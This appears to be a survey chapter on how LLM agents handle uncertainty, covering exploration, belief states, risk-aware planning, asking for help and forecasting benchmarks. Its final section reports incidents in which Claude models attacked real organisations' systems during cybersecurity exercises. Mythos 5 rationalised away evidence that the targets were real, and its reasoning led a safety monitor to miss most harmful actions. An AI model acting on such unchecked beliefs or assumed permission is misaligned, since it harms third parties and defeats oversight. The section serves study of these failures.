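In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) use an established algorithm, posterior sampling, to guide exploration instead of leaving it to the model's judgment. They divide the algorithm's steps among three language models. The first keeps a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. The second reads the description and draws one hypothesis about how the environment works. The third acts as though that hypothesis were true, and the first then updates the description with the results.

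An agent that follows this procedure keeps trying an option as long as it might plausibly be the best. Suppose one button has paid out on three of four presses, and another failed on its only press. If the agent initially treated every payout rate as equally likely, the rate it draws for the second button will be the higher one time in seven, so it has a one in seven chance of pressing that button next, whereas a greedy agent would always press the first.

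With GPT-4o in all three roles, the method did slightly better than the standard algorithm over 100 rounds of the five-button problem, but only when the model that draws the hypotheses ran at a temperature of 1.2. At lower temperatures, its draws favoured the most successful button too often, which is consistent with the biased sampling described in the previous section.

The method also explored better than other language-agent designs in the word game Wordle and on a lock with 720 possible codes. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o first had to list the possible causes of a fault and their probabilities. It sometimes left out the true cause, which sampling then could not find because its probability was zero. The method had a clear lead only when the researchers made sure the list included the true cause.

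Random outcomes made the task harder. In a simulated river, an agent earns a tiny reward for staying downstream and a large one for swimming all the way up, but each stroke upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. GPT-4o couldn't keep its description of the river accurate. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the method matched the standard algorithm on a river with three positions, but on a longer river the model again planned badly. Because the method separates the steps, the researchers could distinguish errors in describing the river from errors in planning.

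### Showing the agent what is uncertain

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that a world model should let an agent query what is currently uncertain, as well as simulate actions. They give the example of a car about to change lanes with an unchecked blind spot. If there is a 5% chance that another car is there, there is a 60% chance that ten simulated lane changes will all look safe. An agent that queries the world model about the blind spot directly learns that it should look first.

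They tested this in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text games from the section on next-state prediction, and in BabyAI, a grid-based game. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers wrote the belief by hand for each game. For a missing object, the belief starts with equal probabilities for all the places where the game could have put it. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, that place's probability becomes zero and the others rise in proportion.

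Some agents could query this belief, some had a simple simulator that checked whether an action was valid, and some had both. Agents with both outperformed the plain agent in every case and usually performed best. Sonnet already did very well on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so it gained mainly speed there. It gained more on BabyAI, where it had more room to improve.

In a separate test, the belief helped the agent more than a simple record of what it had already seen did. Another experiment used a version of ALFWorld in which objects were more likely to be in some places than in others. Agents that received only a list of possible places eventually did about as well as agents that also received the probabilities, but took longer. With five places and the probabilities used in this experiment, searching the most likely places first takes 2.0 searches on average, compared with 3.0 in random order.

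Part of the benefit probably came from extra facts about the game. In one task, Sonnet had to find an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the belief, it ran out of moves while searching places where the game never puts eggs. The belief listed only the possible places, so it gave Sonnet information about the game's rules as well as a measure of uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their results show the value of an accurate belief but not how to learn one.

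*Belief-State Engine* goes further and takes the belief calculation away from the language model. An ordinary program performs the two-step update from the first section and shows the model only the resulting probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. The paper proves that the model then has the same chance of choosing each action after any two histories that lead to the same belief, but it doesn't prove that the model will choose well.

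One test was a classic puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1. Each time the agent listens, the sound indicates the correct door with 85% probability. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe yields an average of 10 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = −6.5. If two sounds agree, that door is safe with 97% probability, and opening it yields an average of +6.7.

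GPT-4o opened a door immediately in every game, whether it had only the latest sound or kept a belief in its own words. It succeeded in 32 of 40 games in each case. With the calculated probabilities, it listened an average of 1.45 times before opening a door and succeeded in 38 of 40 games. The exact probabilities seem to have led it to gather more information. But in a separate run of 25 games with the same settings, it succeeded only 84% of the time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

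The other test was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, which has 64 possible hidden states. The exact belief did not clearly improve total reward. The agent that recorded its belief in its own words had the highest average reward, but the differences were well within the range of chance.

The program also needs the correct probability for each transition and observation. If listening were only 70% reliable, the agent's choice would be 84% likely to be right after two matching sounds, and opening the door would lose 7.1 on average. A program that assumed 85% reliability would instead calculate a 97% chance, and the agent would open the door. The program wouldn't detect this change, because it raises an alarm only when it receives an observation to which it had assigned zero probability.

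*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with less need for hand-built states. The method arranges the assumptions in a language model's own reasoning into a decision tree, then scores each path by how likely the scenario is, how much the action would help and how much effort it would take. In two tests where several agents had to cooperate, this worked better than relying on frequent messages between them. However, the tree can't include a possibility that the model's reasoning never mentioned.

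### Keeping the whole range of outcomes

A planner with correct probabilities can still choose badly if it treats the most likely outcome as certain. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two stocks. One always earns 0.9, and the other earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. Reasoning via Planning, the tree search from the section on planning trials, samples the next state from its world model several times and keeps the most frequent result. It therefore values the second stock at 1 and buys it, although that stock's expected profit is 0.6.

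PlanU lets each action in the search tree lead to several states. For each action, it stores quantiles of the return, such as the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. After each attempt, it adjusts the quantiles towards the result. It also favours unfamiliar states, so that the search doesn't settle on one route too soon.

PlanU was tested on a block-stacking puzzle in which each move had a 20% chance of failing. With Mistral-7B, a small language model, it solved 80% of four-step puzzles and 56% of six-step puzzles, compared with 51% and 17% for Reasoning via Planning. On the longest puzzles, PlanU's advantage was smaller with a second small model and disappeared with a third.

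These results provide little evidence about how well language models work as simulators, because PlanU takes its next states from the real environment. It has to try actions many times, which is acceptable in a puzzle but not when an action deletes a database. Its stored returns come from those trials, so it would need new trials if the environment changed. Deng and colleagues tested PlanU experimentally but give no formal guarantee.

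Storing a distribution of returns does not make a planner cautious. By default, PlanU ranks actions by their average return plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. An optional version also adds the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the return, which favours uncertain actions. This gap can miss rare large losses. If an action has a 92% chance of gaining 1 and an 8% chance of losing 9, both percentiles are 1 and the gap is zero.

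### Planning with a model that may be wrong

A planner can allow for errors in its world model by using an ensemble, a group of models trained separately, and being pessimistic when they disagree. Suppose three models give one action a 96%, 95% and 94% chance of success and another action 99%, 98% and 88%. Both average 95%. If success gains 1 and failure loses 9, a pessimistic planner that uses the lowest estimates values the first action at +0.4 and the second at −0.2, so it chooses the first.

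*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a method for reinforcement learning from recorded data, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward. The penalty is larger when the world model is more uncertain at that step. If it is always large enough to offset the possible effect of the model's errors, a plan's predicted value is never higher than its true expected value. This holds for every plan, including one that the search selects because the model's errors make it look better than it is.

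In practice, an ensemble's penalty isn't known to be large enough. Yu and colleagues estimate it from the networks' own uncertainty and acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Models trained on the same data can also make the same error, and the penalty is then small because their predictions agree. Language models trained on similar text are likely to have this problem, and repeated answers from a single model are even less independent.

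A change in the environment can go unnoticed for the same reason. If an update makes deletions permanent but leaves the page looking the same, all the models may still predict that the agent can undo a deletion. Pessimism also discourages exploration, because an agent that avoids every uncertain action never finds out which ones are safe.

### Asking for help

An agent can also hand a decision to a person when it isn't sure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The language model lists the possible actions, along with "an option not listed here", and the system reads the probability the model assigns to each.

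Before using the robot, the researchers collect example situations with known correct actions and record the probability the model gives each one. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at or above the cut-off. It acts if one option is left and otherwise asks for help. If the cut-off is 20% and the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot asks which one the person means.

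KnowNo guarantees that the remaining options will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided the new situation comes from the same population as the examples. In that case, the probability the model gives its correct action is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but such a model will leave more options in, so the robot will ask more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the step where the correct action had the lowest probability, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

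However, the 90% is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. If the robot acts alone half the time and all of the errors fall in that half, 20% of its unassisted actions would be wrong. If a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the robot would then lose an average of 1.0 each time it acted alone. The guarantee therefore does not show that an unassisted action meets a 90% threshold.

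The guarantee also weakens when the environment changes. If 30% of new situations are of a kind that never appeared in the examples, the guarantee applies only to the other 70%, and the guaranteed rate falls from 90% to 63%. The robot may not ask for help more often, because the model can assign a high probability to the wrong action in an unfamiliar situation. Restoring the guarantee requires collecting new examples with known correct actions and recalculating the cut-off.

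## Forecasts and incidents in the real world

Most of the tests so far used questions whose answers already existed. Forecasting future events is a stronger test of a model's probabilities because the answers can't be in its training data. After the events, researchers can score every probability, including those no agent would have acted on.

Backtesting gives faster results. Researchers ask about past events and try to keep the outcomes from the model, but the answers can leak. The model may have read about the event in training, or a search limited to earlier dates may return a page that someone has since updated. Questions written from later news reports can also give clues, since asking whether a minister will resign suggests that something happened to the minister.

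Even a few leaked answers can noticeably improve a model's backtest score. If a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but the answers to one question in ten leak and it scores close to zero on those, the backtest will give about 0.18. That improvement of 0.02 is as large as the gap between the best language model and the best human forecasters in late 2025.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids these leaks by using only questions that nobody can answer yet. Software generates and regularly updates the questions. Half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people trade on or estimate the chance of an event. The rest are dataset questions, generated from records such as share prices and economic statistics. For comparison, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records)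 answered 200 of the questions in 2024.

The median public forecast at first ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model in that comparison, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters.

The leaderboard now uses a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The table lists the 2026 results for market questions as adjusted Brier scores, converted back from the index. The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the August figures come from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026).

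| Market questions | Best-known AI system | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| August 2026 | 0.055 | 0.060 |

The superforecasters' score got worse although their forecasts never changed. Dominus traces this to the scale, which shifts as the pool of questions gets harder. The AI system in the August row is Cassi, which combines news searches with forecasts from several models. Its lead is too small to show that it is better.

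In July, the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. According to Lightning Rod, a company with its own model on the leaderboard, the superforecasters still ranked first that month across all questions combined, with an index of 69.3 (equivalent to a Brier score of 0.094).

The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and not in teams. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

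A second problem is that forecasters receive the market price along with each market question. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. This comparison is slightly unfair because the forecasters saw a price that was ten days older. But three quarters of the leaderboard entries would have done at least as well by copying that older price.

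### The model, its search and the average

Some models can do little without outside information such as the price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without it. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have given them 70.9.

Tournaments offer a more direct comparison with people. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran one in which 173 forecasting bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. A team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 points below the professionals to 2.4 points above, so either team could have been better. In mid-2025, the bot team was 20 points behind.

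The gap shrank further in the next tournament, to 0.26 points, and was again not significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

To compare models, Metaculus also ran 65 simple bots with the same prompt. GPT-5.1 ranked first among them, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of the next eleven. It was the only one of them to reach the top 20 in the main tournament. The bots that did better usually had more elaborate software for research and forecasting. Some may also have used better models, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how much the software contributed.

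Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a strong model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. Search seems to account for much of this gain. Prize-winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the other bots. This correlation may not be causal, since a developer who adds a second source has probably taken more care over everything else too. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, also calls effective search arguably the most critical component.

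Averaging several forecasts reduces random variation, which can be large. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), researchers ran a forecaster built on a small Qwen model twice on the same questions. Its answers differed by an average of 6 percentage points between runs, even though each answer was the median of five forecasts. An agent that acts only when the forecast chance of success is at least 90% could therefore act after one run and hold off after the next.

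But averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. If each forecast's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n forecasts has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten of them reduces the variance by 18%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 20%. Adding weak forecasters can make the average worse. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

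Forecasting agents tend to agree with one another. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents predicted all 104 matches. All four got the same eight matches wrong, each time by backing the favourite. A team with a 60% chance of winning fails to win 40% of the time, so backing it isn't necessarily a mistake. But when the agents make the same choices, combining their predictions adds little.

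### Rare and distant events

The Brier score is a poor measure of the errors that matter most to a cautious agent. Suppose a model gives an action a 99% chance of success when the true chance is 89%. The error adds only 0.01 to the model's expected Brier score, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. But if the agent gains 1 from success and loses 9 from failure, it expects to gain 0.9 on average when it actually loses 0.1.

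Detecting errors at the extremes also takes many forecasts. If a model gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each and their true chance is 3%, there is a 19% probability that at most one will happen and the forecasts will look accurate. A single surprise is even weaker evidence. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. AI has since solved one. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen one time in twenty, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to attribute to chance.

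Distant events pose a similar problem because the results take years to arrive. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this wait by using Freeciv, a strategy game like the one in CivWorldBench. The forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen up to 210 turns later. The researchers then let the game continue to check the predictions.

Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on events 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. By the decomposition in the first section, a calibrated forecaster can't score worse than 0.25, so the long-range forecasts were miscalibrated on these questions. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the game state doesn't explain the errors. Bad luck might explain some of them, because all the questions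 came from eleven games.

The models also underestimated the chance of large losses. They forecast a level that each civilisation's treasury would have a 10% chance of falling below, but at the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell below it.

### Related questions and later corrections

Researchers can find some errors in long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Two of the checks are identities like those in the section on sampling: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B) + P(A and B). Two wordings of the same question must also get the same answer. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second, so a model shouldn't give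 a landing on Mars by 2035 a higher probability than a landing by 2040.

Failing a check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but passing all four is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes.

Developers can also correct forecasts after the model has made them. According to Metaculus, most winners of its tournaments do this and also set a minimum and a maximum for their forecasts. These limits prevent very bad scores when a near-certain forecast turns out to be wrong. However, a planning agent whose forecasts were capped at 95% could never take an action that requires a probability of 99%.

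*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction based on a beta-Bernoulli model, which treats the probability of an event as uncertain and describes that uncertainty with a beta distribution. For example, beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have a mean of 90%, but their standard deviations are 9 and 3 percentage points. Only the mean matters for a single decision with fixed payoffs, but the spread can help an agent decide whether to look for more evidence first.

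Correcting a forecast can also show that it contains nothing useful. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast the next day's market risk from a language model's scores for the news. The correction the researchers fitted to data from 2022 gave these scores a weight of zero, which removed them from the forecast. The scores did not improve the forecasts, although a count of the headlines did.

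### Predicting an event and predicting an action's effect

Even an excellent forecasting record covers only part of what a planner needs. An agent has to predict outcomes that may depend on what it does next, such as whether its server goes down, whereas an election result doesn't depend on the forecast. A tournament also scores every forecast, but an agent usually sees only the results of the actions it takes.

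In Alexander's example, a weak economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win that year's elections and continue into 2027. A forecast that the economy will be weak in 2027 if they win could then be accurate even if their policies had no effect on it. This example has the same structure as the garden sprinkler in the section on causal reasoning. Alexander also reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around late 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

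Prediction markets can't show whether a model correctly predicts the effect of a change, because only one version of history takes place. A game can be replayed with one thing changed, as in CivWorldBench. In ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Telling the nine models about the change brought each one's average forecast closer to what happened in the changed game.

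This is encouraging, but in a separate trial with Claude Opus 4.5, adding the real change of government as a condition made the forecasts much worse. It raised the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360, whereas adding a condition that changed nothing left the score almost the same, at 0.165. The model was clearly responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". The researchers present both experiments as demonstrations, and they tested only two interventions.

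### Acting on a false belief

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

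The important latent state was whether the systems within reach were real. A model with these instructions should initially assign a high probability to their being simulated, but enough evidence to the contrary should reverse that. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that they are real, then makes five independent observations that are each three times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. The odds that the systems are real rise from 1:99 to 243:99, which is a probability of 71%.

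This works only if the model predicts that a simulation would look different from the real world. One of the models, an internal research model, ran tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so no further observation could count against that theory.

Anthropic checked the models' reading of the evidence by showing it, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the same models. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly stated this at only 1% of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. Some difference is reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen the earlier material that made a simulation plausible. For Mythos 5, the copies were also answering a direct question, while the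 1% counts only unprompted remarks. Still, given so many signs of a real system, the model should have expressed more doubt that it was in a simulation.

A false belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In July, the company's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment withdraws that explanation after an experiment in which researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only telling the model outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the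 original plan every time.

In one follow-up, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. If the harm from being wrong is more than 19 times the benefit of success, a 5% chance is too high to go ahead. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% without any new evidence. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning biased, and separately describes the model's willingness to risk harm for the sake of its task as reckless.

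Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. In this case, the model's belief about permission did guide its actions.

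A model's mistaken belief can also mislead the system meant to catch it. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences.

The four incidents took place in seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. They show that capable models can act on real systems while explaining away evidence that the systems are real, but not how often this happens. The company searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, but the model probably had no internet access in most of them, so dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate.

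Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises to study the behaviour in more runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only when their output described their surroundings as simulated, which was correct in these tests.
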